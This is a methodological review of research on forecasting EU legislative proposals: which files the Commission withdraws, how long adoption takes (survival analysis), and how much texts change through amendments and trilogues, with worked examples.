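| | Emissions trading reform (two linked files) | Charging and refuelling stations | CountEmissions EU (a common method for calculating transport emissions) |
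|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned opinions | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Amendments | 1,500 | 1,080 | 349 |
| Result when they wrote | Adopted at first reading | Adopted at first reading | Still open after 32 months, at second reading |

Early opposition did not predict which proposal would take longest. CountEmissions EU drew no reasoned opinions and the fewest amendments but took the longest. Emissions trading moved faster, even though Parliament voted down its main text by 340 to 265 before approving a negotiated version by 413 to 167. Siltberg Almlöf and Utter suggest this was because the EU had been revising the emissions trading law for nearly twenty years, while CountEmissions EU had to create its rules from scratch.

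None of the three was withdrawn, so the comparison gives evidence about delay but not about failure. The two students also acknowledge that their scoring rests on judgement, and they did not intend the scores as forecasts.

### How rare outcomes limit the estimates

Reh and colleagues used twelve predictors to explain 151 listings, or about 13 listings per predictor. A common rule of thumb is at least ten, so there are enough listings to study traits that differ from file to file, such as age or subject.

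They are much less adequate for Euroscepticism, gridlock and national elections. Each of these has a single value per year, shared by every file open at the time, so the study has about twelve values of each, however many file-years it contains. Reh and colleagues corrected their margins of error for repeated observations of the same file, but that doesn't correct for repeated observations of the same year. Anything else that happened in the same years could produce the same pattern. For example, Euroscepticism peaked under the second Barroso Commission (2010–2014), when the Commission was also clearing out old technical proposals. They controlled for which Commission was in office, but twelve years leave little room to separate the two.

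Some effects also differed between Commissions. Technical proposals were especially likely to be listed under Barroso, but not under Juncker. Press coverage protected files from being listed only under Juncker. The effect of core state powers fell just short of statistical significance in separate analyses of each Commission. Only eight listings date from Barroso's first term, too few to analyse.

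The measure of press coverage is also a problem for forecasters because it averages coverage from the proposal to the end of the file, including articles published after the year being predicted. Newspapers write more about laws that are close to adoption, so coverage may seem to protect proposals partly because successful ones attract more of it.

### Announced and actual withdrawals

Reh and colleagues predicted announcements of withdrawal, while Boranbay-Akan and colleagues and Palomo Hernández counted completed withdrawals. Most announced withdrawals are completed. The Commission kept eight, or about 5%, of the roughly 149 files it listed for withdrawal between 2006 and 2018. Of the 25 ordinary files it listed in 2025, one stayed open.

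Withdrawals missing from the Commission's yearly lists are a more serious problem. The Commission withdrew the macro-financial assistance and pesticides proposals outside those lists, so a study of the lists would record both withdrawals as never announced. Surprise withdrawals tend to follow a political dispute, so the lists probably understate the role of politics.

Neither measure distinguishes between abandoning a policy and abandoning only a particular text. Reh and colleagues illustrate the effect of core state powers with two sets of proposals, on visas and on border checks, which the Juncker Commission withdrew after criticism from the Council. Revised versions of both later became law, so the originals should be counted as replaced rather than failed.

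News reports are a poor source for the number and timing of withdrawals. In February 2025, Euronews described all 37 proposals listed for withdrawal as "officially shelved". *The European Commission withdraws the Proposal for a Regulation on Standard Essential Patents*, by the Spanish law firm Garrigues, also treated the listing as the withdrawal itself. A dataset built from such reports will date withdrawals too early and count too many.

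### The simplification drive since 2025

All the statistical evidence predates the second von der Leyen Commission, which took office in December 2024 and promised to cut regulation. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2025* (2025) lists 18 planned legislative initiatives, 11 of which aim wholly or largely at simplification.

Timing within a Commission's term still helps predict withdrawals. The Commission listed 25 ordinary files for withdrawal in its first programme and seven in its second, the peak and fall that Reh and colleagues would predict. Age also still helps predict withdrawals, as the proposals withdrawn in 2025 had a median age of seven years. The reasons for withdrawal look more like those under Juncker than those under Barroso, because only six of the 21 ordinary files were obsolete.

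But six of the 21 were proposed in 2022 or later. One was the 2023 regulation on standard essential patents, which cover technology that every maker of a standardised product must use. It would have required patent owners and manufacturers to try conciliation before going to court. Parliament adopted its position in February 2024, but a year later the Commission listed the file for withdrawal because it did not foresee an agreement. The formula above gives a file in its third year a 7.5% chance of being listed for withdrawal in a new Commission's first programme.

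The older studies don't measure whether a proposal goes against the current Commission's programme. Their closest variable is whether a proposal extends the EU's powers, and between 2006 and 2018 proposals that did were, if anything, less likely to be listed for withdrawal. The patents regulation, the AI Liability Directive and the Green Claims Directive would all have added EU rules where there were few, and the Commission has now listed all three. Three cases can't prove that the effect has reversed, but forecasters should no longer assume that extending the EU's powers protects a proposal.

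### Predictors by strength of evidence

The odds ratios below come from Reh and colleagues' fullest model, and the 95% ranges are based on their standard errors. A ratio above 1 means withdrawal is more likely, and a range that includes 1 means there may be no effect.

| Predictor | Odds ratio for a listing (95% range) | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Commission has already listed the file | Not applicable; about 95% of listed files were withdrawn in 2006–2018 | Strong, and similar in 2025 |
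| Each extra year on the agenda | 1.82 (1.59–2.09) | Strong, and consistent with the 2025 withdrawals |
| First or last year of a Commission | 4.80 (2.9–8.0) | Strong, and consistent with the 2025 and 2026 lists |
| New substance, compared with a technical text | 0.46 (0.30–0.70) | Moderate; no effect under Juncker |
| Longer, more complex proposal | 0.71 (0.54–0.94) | Moderate |
| Core state powers | 2.35 (1.3–4.2) | Moderate; uncertain within each Commission |
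| More press coverage | 0.47 (0.24–0.94) | Weak to moderate; partly measured in hindsight |
| Euroscepticism, per percentage point | 1.35 (1.18–1.55) | Weak; about twelve yearly values |
| Wider gridlock interval | 4.64 (0.8–25) | Weak; about twelve yearly values |
| Extends the EU's powers | 0.63 (0.36–1.1) | Weak; possibly reversed since 2025 |
| Reasoned opinions | No estimate | Weak; they predict opposition in the Council better than withdrawal |
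| National elections | 0.48 (0.07–3.6) | No reliable effect |

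## Studies of how long proposals take

The Commission is more likely to withdraw old proposals, but most proposals become law before they get old. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate both how likely a proposal of a given age is to pass soon and how likely the Commission is to withdraw it. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can estimate both. Political scientists have applied it to EU proposals since the 1990s, when König and Schulz (1997) analysed every proposal for binding legislation from 1984 to 1994.

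### How survival analysis works

The survivor function is the share of proposals still pending at each age. The hazard is the chance that a proposal pending at the start of a period ends during that period. If the hazard is 10% in the first year and 50% in the second, the survivor function at two years is 45% (0.9 × 0.5).

Survival analysis counts a proposal that is still pending, called a censored file, as open up to its current age and then drops it from the calculation. This is sound as long as the dropped files would have progressed like those that remain. Most censored files are censored because they are recent, so the main danger is that new proposals progress differently from old ones.

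Adoption and withdrawal are competing risks, because whichever comes first rules out the other. The table lists ten invented files by their age when they ended or, if they are still pending, their age today.

| Age in months | What happened | Files followed to this age | Estimated share adopted | Estimated share withdrawn | Estimated share open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Adopted | 10 | 10% | 0% | 90% |
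| 14 | Adopted | 9 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| 17 | Adopted | 8 | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| 24 | Adopted | 7 | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| 26 | Still pending | 6 | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| 30 | Withdrawn | 5 | 40% | 12% | 48% |
| 36 | Adopted | 4 | 52% | 12% | 36% |
| 40 | Still pending | 3 | 52% | 12% | 36% |
| 50 | Withdrawn | 2 | 52% | 30% | 18% |
| 60 | Still pending | 1 | 52% | 30% | 18% |

At 30 months, for example, the estimated share of files still open is 60%, and one of the five files followed that far is withdrawn. The hazard is one in five, so a fifth of the 60%, or 12 points, moves from "open" to "withdrawn". At 36 months, one of the last four files passes, so a quarter of the remaining 48%, again 12 points, moves to "adopted". In general, when one of n open files is adopted or withdrawn, the share open falls by 1/n of its value, and the share for that outcome rises by the same amount.

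The five adopted files took 20 months on average, with a median of 17. But the estimated chance that a new proposal has become law doesn't pass 50% until month 36. The average is much lower because it leaves out the five files that had not passed.

Treating withdrawn files as pending, a common shortcut, would raise the share adopted by month 36 from 52% to 55% here, because it assumes that the withdrawn file could still have passed. The error grows with the number of withdrawals.

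Four and a half years into the 2019–2024 term, the European Parliamentary Research Service put the average time for laws agreed at first reading at 15 months. Parliament's figure for the whole term was two months higher, probably in part because slow files finished last.

Most researchers use a Cox model to compare different kinds of file. It assumes that each trait multiplies the hazard by a fixed amount, the hazard ratio, whatever the file's age. If a trait has a hazard ratio of 1.3 for adoption, an open file with that trait is about 30% more likely to pass in any given week than an otherwise similar file without it. A forecaster can estimate the share of the faster group still open at a given age by raising the share for ordinary files to the power of the ratio. If half of ordinary files are open after 24 months, and none are withdrawn, about 41% of the faster group will still be open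 (0.5 to the power of 1.3).

### Voting rules and Parliament's powers

The best-supported finding is that proposals pass faster when the Council can decide by qualified majority, and more slowly when Parliament has more say. Schulz and König (2000) found that these two factors affected duration far more than anything else they tested. König (2007) studied all Commission proposals from 1984 to 1999 and confirmed both effects, although Parliament's was modest. Golub (2007) judged that the four survival studies published by then were unreliable because of their methods, but a better model still showed that qualified majority voting sped proposals up and a greater say for Parliament slowed them down.

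The clearest effect sizes come from much older proposals. Golub and Ovádek (2024), in *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making*, analysed proposals from 1973–1976, following them until 1981. For proposals made before December 1974, when national leaders agreed to stop insisting on unanimity, majority voting raised the hazard of adoption by nearly 30% three weeks after the proposal and by 125% after a year. Among these proposals, it made the hazard about five times as high for directives and 43% higher for regulations. Golub and Ovádek found no significant change after the December 1974 agreement, which suggests that the formal voting rule had mattered all along.

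Their model also shows how a fixed hazard ratio can mislead by averaging an effect that changes over time. Consulting Parliament roughly halved the hazard at three months, but by their coefficients the effect had disappeared after about eight months.

Häge (2012) points out that the theories usually cited to explain these findings make no explicit predictions about duration. Whatever the explanation, neither factor helps distinguish between AI proposals, because practically every file under the ordinary legislative procedure has both majority voting and full powers for Parliament.

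### More members, more disagreement

Researchers disagree about whether EU law-making has slowed as the EU has gained members. Hertz and Leuffen (2011), in *Too Big to Run?*, found that enlargements slowed it, as they had expected on the grounds that larger groups find it harder to organise decisions. Golub (2007) found the opposite for the most important types of legislation. Toshkov (2017), in *The impact of the Eastern enlargement on the decision-making capacity*, compared files proposed before and after ten countries joined in May 2004. The survivor curves for all ordinary files were nearly identical, but more than 60% of the later directives had passed after two years, compared with a little under 50% of the earlier ones.

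The studies conflict partly because they covered different mixtures of laws, and the result depends on which type dominates the sample. Hertz and Leuffen pooled directives, regulations and decisions, while Golub's 2007 data covered only directives. Golub (2023), in *EUPROPS*, later showed that regulations have slowed throughout the EU's history. Decisions slowed until 1995 and then sped up, while directives sped up in the 1970s and early 1980s and then slowed until about 2005.

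A second reason is that two other changes happened around the time of the enlargement. In November 2004, six months after it, Parliament adopted guidelines that tightened its control over negotiators, and deals at first reading were also becoming more common. Toshkov's curves compare the years before and after 2004 without controlling for anything else, so they cannot separate the effects of the three changes. The safest conclusion is that enlargement did not dramatically slow the ordinary procedure.

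Disagreement among governments should affect how long a proposal takes more than the number of governments does. *Time is of the essence* (Kirpsza 2022) reports that König found proposals took longer when governments' preferences were further apart, as did Hertz and Leuffen. Klüver and Sagarzazu found the same for differences between the EU institutions.

The kind of disagreement may also affect how long adoption takes. Hobmaier's (2023) master's thesis, *Legislative Duration in the European Union*, found that left–right conflict in the Council delayed adoption, while conflict over European integration was associated with faster adoption. Estimates like these infer governments' positions from party manifestos, which describe a party's general outlook and may not match its government's position on a particular law.

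### Deals at first reading

An early deal shortens the whole procedure because it avoids a second reading. In *Time to Decide*, Toshkov and Rasmussen (2012) asked whether negotiators also rush the first reading. They measured the time from proposal to Parliament's first-reading vote for all 899 files from July 1999 to July 2009, and separated early deals from files that passed with few or no amendments.

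| How the file ended | Average first reading |
|---|---|
| First reading, few or no amendments | 7.4 months |
| First reading, negotiated deal | 11.2 months |
| Second reading | 9.6 months |
| Third reading | 11.2 months |

In the simplest model, first readings lasted 8% longer, or about one month, for files settled by an early negotiated deal than for files settled at second reading. The difference disappeared once the model allowed for the general slowdown after 2004, which lengthened first readings by 28%. Among 45 prominent and disputed files, however, an early deal lengthened the first reading by 55%, or more than six months, and by 46% after allowing for the slowdown.

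These results suggest that negotiators handle disputed laws more slowly at first reading because they have to settle everything there. But the sample was only 45 files, and the researchers left out unfinished files because they did not yet know at which stage those would end. Second readings were also much more common then. Most laws now pass at first reading, so for most files forecasters need to estimate how long the trilogues will last.

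### Length, novelty and legal form

Long proposals take longer. Hurka and Haag (2019), in *How policy complexity affects the duration of legislative negotiations in the EU*, compared proposals near the bottom of the range of complexity (the 5th percentile) with those near the top (the 95th). Their data covered 889 proposals under the ordinary procedure between 2009 and 2018. They measured three things:

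- **Size**, counted in recitals (the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law), paragraphs, points and similar units. Larger proposals took much longer, and the gap was widest about two years after publication.
- **Cross-references**, within the text and to other EU laws. These had a much smaller effect, which appeared late in the process.
- **Language**, measured by how varied the wording was. Varied wording slowed proposals at first, but after about two years the simply worded ones became harder to finish.

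Hurka and Haag attribute the odd result on language to the repetitive clauses that give the Commission power to adopt delegated acts. These clauses make a text look simple, but the institutions often fight over them. A similar dispute over who should take decisions also delayed the macro-financial assistance proposal.

Hobmaier estimates that a highly complex proposal with little left–right conflict in the Council is more likely to have passed by a given date than a simple proposal with a lot of such conflict. This comparison could be distorted if the Commission adjusted the complexity of its proposals to political conditions, but Hobmaier tested for this and found that the Commission does not.

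Directives take longer to adopt than other laws, but the usual figures exaggerate the difference. In Golub's 2023 data, which cover every procedure, the Council typically took about 600 days to adopt a directive and 70 to adopt a regulation, but many of those regulations were routine. In Toshkov and Rasmussen's sample, the first reading of a directive took only about 12% longer than that of a regulation, after controlling for the number of amendments, the policy area and the novelty of the text. That smaller gap is the better guide for an AI proposal. Laws that amended or consolidated earlier ones had first readings about 11% shorter than new laws.

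### Elections, crises and political priorities

Deadlines speed up negotiations. Kirpsza studied 599 controversial laws that the Commission proposed and the co-legislators passed between 1999 and 2009. Urgent files moved faster, and so did files negotiated before a European election. Trading concessions within one proposal also shortened the process. Packages that tied several proposals together lengthened it, as did a wide ideological gap between the two chief negotiators, Parliament's rapporteur and the government holding the Council's six-month presidency.

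The sample contains only laws that passed, so the results can't show how much a deadline improves the chance of adoption. They do support the claim that successful negotiations tend to finish before the election. A proposal published in January 2027 will have about 27 months until Parliament's last sittings before the 2029 election, slightly longer than the average non-urgent law took from proposal to signature.

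Kirpsza's review of earlier studies cites Klüver and Sagarzazu's finding that decisions also come faster near the end of each Council presidency. The reviewed studies reached conflicting results on workload. Golub found that a heavier workload slowed law-making, as did Klüver and Sagarzazu, but Hurka and Haag found the opposite for the years since the Lisbon Treaty. The studies cover different periods, and the number of Commission proposals of all types fell from 752 in 1986 to 261 in 2019. A heavy workload in recent years may also be a sign that an election is near, when Parliament passes more laws.

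Priorities set by national leaders are harder to assess. Their summit body, the European Council, has no vote on laws, but it often names proposals in its conclusions. Bressanelli, Koop and colleagues (2025), in *The European Council*, found that it had mentioned about 20% of laws under the ordinary procedure since 1999, favouring laws that redistribute money or extend the EU's powers. Bressanelli, Koop and Reh (2026), in *In the shadow of the European Council*, expected such attention to speed up law-making. However, Bressanelli and colleagues found that in a crisis laws passed faster whether or not the leaders had made them a priority. A forecaster should therefore give more weight to the emergency than to a mention in summit conclusions.

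### Errors in the EU's databases

Most of these studies use data that researchers extracted automatically from two official databases, Prelex and EUR-Lex, which the EU later merged. Golub checked the databases against 23 years of Commission and Council archives and built a corrected dataset, EUPROPS. It contains 29,964 proposals from 1958 to 2021, of which 4,188 were in neither database.

The dataset that Hertz and Leuffen used and another widely used one by Häge both lacked almost all proposals made before 1975 and nearly 17% of those in the Commission's main document series from 1975 to 2011. They also counted reports, letters and amended versions as new proposals. Thousands of entries had missing or conflicting titles, legal bases, dates or outcomes.

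Missing end dates especially distort survival analysis, because a law without one looks like a pending file. In the invented example, if the database had no end date for the file adopted at 14 months and listed it as pending at 60, the estimated share adopted by month 36 would fall from 52% to 42%, and the estimate would not reach half in any month.

Golub did not rerun the earlier duration models, so it is unknown how much each result would change. But the corrected data overturn the common view that EU law-making was paralysed in the 1960s and 1970s. The median time to adoption was about 45 days in the early 1960s and 70 in the early 1980s. It then rose from 70 days in 1987 to 154 in 2008, which fits the slowdown König found with the older data. Results from Golub and Ovádek's models, which use the corrected data, are also consistent with earlier studies on majority voting and Parliament.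 The broad findings therefore look more reliable than the exact effect sizes, and the disputed effect of enlargement most needs retesting.

EUPROPS excludes pending and withdrawn files from its medians, so the most recent medians are too low. It shows that Parliament and the Council had adopted only 69% of the 2021 proposals by July 2023, but many of the rest were still pending.

The risk is probably smaller for recent ordinary files, because many of the gaps are in records from before 1984 and records of minor decisions. Toshkov and Rasmussen also took their dates mainly from Parliament's Legislative Observatory, which Golub did not check. Someone building a reference class of thirty digital laws can check every start and end date by hand in an afternoon.

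### What a forecaster can know on publication day

Some of the predictors become known only during the negotiations. Studies of finished files can include them, but a forecaster cannot use them on the first day.

| Predictor | When it is known | Effect on duration | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Publication day | Shorter | Strong, but the same for nearly all ordinary files |
| Directive instead of regulation | Publication day | Longer, by about 12% at first reading | Strong on direction |
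| Amends or consolidates existing law | Publication day | First reading about 11% shorter | Moderate |
| Size of the text | Publication day | Longer, most clearly around two years | Moderate |
| Urgency or a coming election | Usually publication day | Shorter | Moderate; laws that passed only |
| Left–right conflict in the Council | Roughly on publication day, but governments change | Longer | Moderate; measured from manifestos |
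| Gap between chief negotiators | After Parliament appoints a rapporteur; presidencies rotate | Longer | One study |
| Parliament's amendments | Months later | First reading 10% longer for every 83 amendments | Moderate |
| Deal at first reading | Near the end | Shorter overall, but a longer first reading | Strong for the whole procedure |

A first forecast should therefore use the predictors known on publication day and the survival curve of similar files. The forecaster can adjust it as new information arrives. If the file is still open after two years, the forecaster should start again from the similar files that also lasted that long. In the invented example, a new proposal had a 52% chance of passing within 36 months. Of every 100 proposals, 60 were still open after 24 months and 12 of those passed by month 36, so a file still open at 24 months had only a 20% chance of passing by then.

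## Studies of how much proposals change

Duration studies count a proposal as adopted whether the co-legislators passed it word for word or rewrote most of it, so a company preparing for a new duty can't learn from them whether that duty will remain in the final law. To study how proposals change, some researchers use software to compare them with the adopted laws. Others track the amendments that members of Parliament table, or interview experts about what each side wanted and got.

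### Counting changed words

Computer comparisons measure text reuse, the wording that a later document takes over from an earlier one. They usually do this with the edit distance, the smallest number of words an editor would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. If a proposal reads "providers shall keep logs for six months" and the law reads "providers should keep logs for at least six months", the change takes one replacement and two insertions. The distance is therefore 3, or 0.33 after dividing by the nine words of the longer version. This scale runs from 0 for identical texts to 1 for texts with no wording in common.

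The same example shows the measure's main weakness, which is that the size of an edit can differ greatly from its legal effect. "At least" turns a fixed period into a minimum, and "should" turns a duty into advice. In a law of 50,000 words, those three word edits would give a distance of 0.00006. *War of Words* (Kristof, Grossglauser and Thiran, 2020) describes a real case from a tobacco law, where members of Parliament disagreed over whether the use of certain additives "should be", "shall be" or "is" allowed. Postponing a duty by a year may change a single digit. Conversely, rewriting the recitals or moving definitions into an annex can produce a high score without changing any duty.

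Hermansson and Cross (2016), in *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts*, checked their edit-distance program, DocuToads, against human coding. They used 20 files that had gone to conciliation, in which other researchers had identified 525 substantive amendments by hand. For each file, they ran pairwise comparisons of the Council's version, Parliament's version and the final law, then compared the program's count for each article with the number of hand-coded amendments. The two were related, which supports using edit distance to measure how much an article changed. But the human coders counted amendments without rating their importance, so the check doesn't show that the program distinguishes important changes from minor ones.

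### Which proposals change most

Rauh (2021), in *One agenda-setter or many?*, measured the edit distance between 2,237 Commission proposals and the resulting laws from 1994 to 2016. Rauh found that some of the Commission's departments, called Directorates-General, anticipate better than others what the co-legislators will accept. Proposals were more likely to stay unchanged if an experienced department had drafted them and if the Commission's departments had coordinated smoothly. Simpler proposals also changed less, as did those on which Parliament had less say.

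Parliament's powers hardly vary between AI proposals, so the useful predictors are the complexity of the text and the department's record. Forecasters know both when a proposal is published.

Researchers have disagreed more about trilogues. Cross and Hermansson (2017), in *Legislative amendments and informal politics in the European Union*, also used edit distances and found that the co-legislators changed proposals more when they negotiated informally. That would matter a great deal because trilogues are now the normal route. Laloux, in *The effect of trilogues on the European Commission's success in legislative negotiations*, suspected that the comparison was unfair. Earlier researchers had grouped files that went through formal negotiation with "trivial agreements", Laloux's term for files that pass at first reading because nobody disagrees about them. This made formal negotiation appear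 to change proposals less than it did.

Laloux tested this on 1,192 files under the ordinary procedure from 1999 to 2016, using Rauh's distances. Of these, 19% were trivial agreements, 50% were trilogue deals at first reading and 7% were trilogue deals at early second reading. The rest went through a full second or third reading. The table compares the edit distances of the other groups with those of files that passed at a full second reading, after controlling for disagreement, complexity, year, type of law and whether the law was new.

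| | Trivial agreements grouped with second readings | Trivial agreements kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Trilogue deals | +0.12 | −0.04 |
| Third reading | +0.17 | +0.06 |
| Trivial agreements | – | −0.28 |
| Share of variation explained | 18% | 30% |

Under the old grouping, trilogue deals changed about 12 more words in every hundred than the comparison group, but under the new grouping they changed slightly fewer. A separate model of the raw number of edits shows a similar pattern, with 77% more edits in trilogue deals under the old grouping and 1% more under the new one. The 2017 finding therefore looks like an effect of easy files, and the move to trilogues is no reason to expect heavier amendment.

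The amount of change differs far more between negotiated and trivial files than between ways of negotiating, so an average over all laws will understate the change to a disputed one. Laloux also notes Rauh's finding that amendment has increased over the years, so older averages will understate it further. The share of trivial files also varies over time. The co-legislators concluded 28% of files without a trilogue in 2019–2024, compared with 19% trivial agreements in Laloux's sample. Even the better model left 70% of the variation unexplained, so a forecaster who knows a file's route, length and legal form should still allow for a wide range.

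All these samples contain only proposals that became law, so the edit distances measure how much a proposal changes if it passes. The samples leave out some of the most heavily amended files, such as the macro-financial assistance proposal.

### Where the words of a law come from

An edit distance measures how much a text changed but not who changed it. Laloux and Delreux, in *Agenda-setting, concession-trading or problem-solving?*, traced the origin of the words in 278 laws that needed trilogues and were adopted between December 2012 and December 2018. They first removed punctuation and very common words and reduced the rest to their stems, so that "conformed" and "conformation" both became "conform". They then removed from each final law the words already in the Commission's proposal, followed by those in the positions that Parliament and the Council had adopted before the trilogues. Any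 words left must have come from the trilogues.

| First appearance of the words in the adopted law | Average share |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal | 63% |
| Positions of both Parliament and the Council | 24% |
| Parliament's position only | 6% |
| Council's position only | 3% |
| Trilogues | 4% |

By this measure, a little over a third of the average negotiated law is new compared with the proposal, and about two-thirds of that new text was in both Parliament's and the Council's positions. The Council usually settles its position after Parliament and can borrow from Parliament's, which may partly explain the overlap.

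The Commission's share of the text was highest for files from Parliament's regional development committee, at 81%, and lowest for those from the employment committee, at 53%. It was also lower for directives than for regulations and decisions. It did not clearly differ as a European election approached. Deals struck near the end of a Council presidency contained less of the Commission's text, perhaps because presidencies leave the hardest negotiations until last. Laloux and Delreux later analysed 219 laws from the same years and found that the Commission's share was lower when there was more conflict between the institutions.

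These figures suggest updating a forecast when the proposal is published and again when both co-legislators have adopted their positions. The proposal contains most of the words of the eventual law. Adding the two positions, which are usually adopted months before a deal, brings the share to about 96%. The remaining 4% can still include important terms. If Parliament wants companies to have 12 months to comply and the Council wants 36, a compromise of 24 sets the compliance deadline but adds only one new word to the law.

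The method also misses deletions because it starts from the final law. If the co-legislators cut a proposal in half and added nothing, the method would attribute 100% of the result to the Commission. This probably makes the Council's 3% too low. Laloux and Delreux point out that governments tend to stay closer to existing law than Parliament does, and so are more likely to delete parts of a proposal than to add to it.

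The method also credits the Commission with ideas it took from others before publishing its proposal. *Examples of Parliament's impact* (Gill, 2024), a collection from Parliament's own research service, names Parliament's work on AI as a leading example of its power to set the agenda, which Parliament uses mainly through resolutions and reports before any proposal exists. A collection of successes can't show how often Parliament has influence, but this one describes a kind of influence that word counts miss.

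### Which amendments get through committee

Kristof and colleagues collected 237,177 amendments that members of the European Parliament proposed between 2009 and 2019. They split these into 449,493 edits, each a continuous run of words that a member wanted to insert, delete or replace. Committees accepted 37.7% of the edits in the 2009–2014 term and 25.7% in the 2014–2019 term.

The averages conceal enormous differences between files:

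| File | Edits proposed | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Transportable pressure equipment | 96 | 97% |
| European capitals of culture | 58 | 48% |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | 3,154 | 9% |
| Energy efficiency labelling | 1,292 | 6% |
| Copyright in the Digital Single Market | 2,657 | 2.6% |
| Screening of foreign direct investment | 1,040 | 2.6% |

A committee can accept a small share of proposed edits and still make many changes to a proposal. The GDPR committee accepted about 280 edits, three times as many as the committee on pressure equipment. Much of the difference in acceptance rates comes from rival edits, because a committee can accept only one of several edits to the same words. Rival edits to the copyright proposal came in groups of 4.3 on average, so at most about a quarter of them could have been accepted.

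Kristof and colleagues built a model in which each member has a strength, each file has a resistance to change, and an edit has the combined strength of the members who sponsor it. If s is the strength of an edit and r is the resistance, the chance that a committee accepts the edit is

e^s ÷ (sum of e^s for all rival edits, including this one + e^r)

Suppose two rival edits each have a strength of 0 and the resistance is 1. Each has a 21% chance (1 ÷ 4.72), and the original text has a 58% chance of surviving. Being the rapporteur on the file added an estimated 1.19 to a member's strength in 2014–2019. If the rapporteur had proposed the first edit, its chance would rise to 47% and its rival's would fall to 14%.

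In *War of Words II*, Kristof, Suresh and colleagues (2021) added information about the members, the files and the wording of the edits. They also let the model learn that a member may be influential on, say, fisheries but not on research. They scored each version by its average log loss, a penalty that is zero when the version gave what happened a probability of 100% and grows as that probability falls. The percentages in the table are these scores converted back into the typical probability that each version gave to the actual outcome.

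| | 2009–2014 | 2014–2019 | 2014–2019, laws new to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 0.796 (45%) | 0.815 (44%) | 0.800 (45%) |
| Strength and resistance only | 0.722 (49%) | 0.766 (46%) | 0.873 (42%) |
| Best model | 0.592 (55%) | 0.632 (53%) | 0.759 (47%) |

The baseline uses only the number of rival edits and how often the original text survived against that many. In the first two columns, the best model cut the loss by 26% and 22%, but the researchers had split the edits at random between training and testing, so the model had usually seen other edits to the same law. The last column matches the task of forecasting a new proposal. There, the best model cut the loss by 5%, and the simpler model did worse than the baseline. Kristof, Suresh and colleagues suggest that Parliament's habits may change over time, and note that the test was hard because the model had to predict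 many future laws at once.

Several features made an edit more likely to succeed:

- **Rapporteur.** This was the most useful single piece of information about an edit. In a contest with the original text alone, it roughly tripled the odds.
- **Type of edit.** Short edits did better than long ones, and insertions did better than deletions or replacements.
- **Committee.** Edits that came from another committee's opinion did somewhat better, as did edits with a written justification. Edits to opinions succeeded more often than edits to the main report, which has more influence on the law.
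- **Wording.** Adding "should" was a sign of success and adding "must" a sign of failure.

A member's nationality, political group and gender added very little. The type of law made almost no difference either.

The result on wording fits *It's All Relative* (2023), a separate analysis of amendments to EU proposals that uses a model to score how far a text departs from neutral language. Members' amendments scored as more biased on average than the Commission's text, and accepted amendments scored as less biased than amendments in general. Mild, technical wording seems to help an amendment get accepted, though members may also choose such wording when they are asking for less.

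These models cover edits only up to the committee's vote, not the plenary, the Council or the trilogues, so an edit counted as accepted may never reach the law. Kristof and colleagues also counted an edit as accepted only if nearly the same words appeared in the committee's text, but committees often settle disputes with a newly worded compromise. A member whose idea survived in other words would count as having lost, which probably makes acceptance look too low on the most disputed files.

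### Positions on a scale from 0 to 100

Interviews can capture what a change means, which word counts can't. The best-known interview dataset is Decision-making in the European Union (DEU), which Thomson, Stokman, Achen and König introduced in *The European Union Decides* (2006). The researchers asked experts close to the negotiations to name the few controversial issues in each proposal. On each issue, the experts put the two most extreme positions at 0 and 100 and placed the other actors' positions and the final outcome in between. They also scored how much each actor cared about the issue (its salience) from 0 to 100.

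The second edition covers 331 issues from 125 proposals that the Commission made between 1996 and 2008, and is based on 349 interviews. Arregui and Perarnaud added 16 randomly selected files for the third edition, which they present in *A new dataset on legislative decision-making in the European Union* (2022). The last of these files became law in 2019.

The simplest forecast from such data is an average of the actors' positions, weighted by each actor's power and the issue's salience to that actor. In an invented example, a proposal gives companies time to prepare for new duties. The shortest period any actor wants, 12 months, is 0 on the scale, and the longest, 36 months, is 100.

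| Actor | Position | Power | Salience | Weight (power × salience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | 0 | 40 | 80 | 3,200 |
| Governments that want a long period | 100 | 35 | 90 | 3,150 |
| Governments that want a shorter one | 25 | 15 | 50 | 750 |
| Commission | 50 | 10 | 60 | 600 |

The weighted average of the positions (total weight 7,700) gives a forecast of 47, or about 23 months. If the co-legislators settled on 24 months, or 50 on the scale, the error would be 3 points. The forecast is sensitive to judgements about salience. If Parliament's salience were halved, the forecast would rise to 60, or about 26 months.

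*The European Union Decides* compared this average, which its contributors call the compromise model, with more complex models. Some followed the formal procedure step by step, including who moves first and which votes each side needs. Others had actors trade support across issues or press weaker opponents to give way. The researchers scored each model by the average distance between its forecasts and the actual outcomes. The procedural models did worst. The weighted average and the Nash bargaining solution, a standard result from game theory, were among the best, and none of the complex models clearly beat the average.

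The average and the Nash solution perform similarly well because they are nearly equal when actors gain much more from having a law than they lose from its content. Let x be the outcome, and let actor i have position xᵢ, power vᵢ and salience sᵢ. Suppose that every actor gains D from having a law and loses sᵢ(x − xᵢ)², so its net gain is D − sᵢ(x − xᵢ)². The Nash solution is the x that maximizes the product of these net gains, each raised to the power vᵢ. If D is much larger than the losses, this is nearly the same as minimizing the sum of vᵢsᵢ(x − xᵢ)². The minimum is at the weighted average, which is the sum of vᵢsᵢxᵢ divided by the sum of vᵢsᵢ.

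The average is therefore a good forecast when every actor would rather have almost any compromise than no law, but a poor one when an actor who can stop the file prefers no law, as the Commission did on macro-financial assistance. The average is always a compromise, so it can't predict a withdrawal or a stalemate. It also fails on yes-or-no questions. If the issue is whether to ban a practice, the outcome must be 0 or 100, so a forecast of 47 will be wrong by about 50 points either way.

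The second edition of the interview data covers fewer than three issues per proposal, so it leaves out most of a long law. The experts interviewed may also remember positions and salience differently once they know who won. *Interview-based datasets for quantitative research on the Council of the EU* identifies five interview collections that researchers have used in several publications. It also describes a newer dataset built from Council debates, which doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

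*DEU IV*, the latest edition, also checks the interviews against documents and amendments. It draws on 119 experts and gives the positions of Parliament's party groups, the Commission and the Council on 113 controversial issues. It covers Parliament's 2019–2024 term, so it is the closest match in time for AI legislation. A forecaster could use its issues to test whether the weighted average still performs well, since the published comparison of models uses proposals from around 2000.

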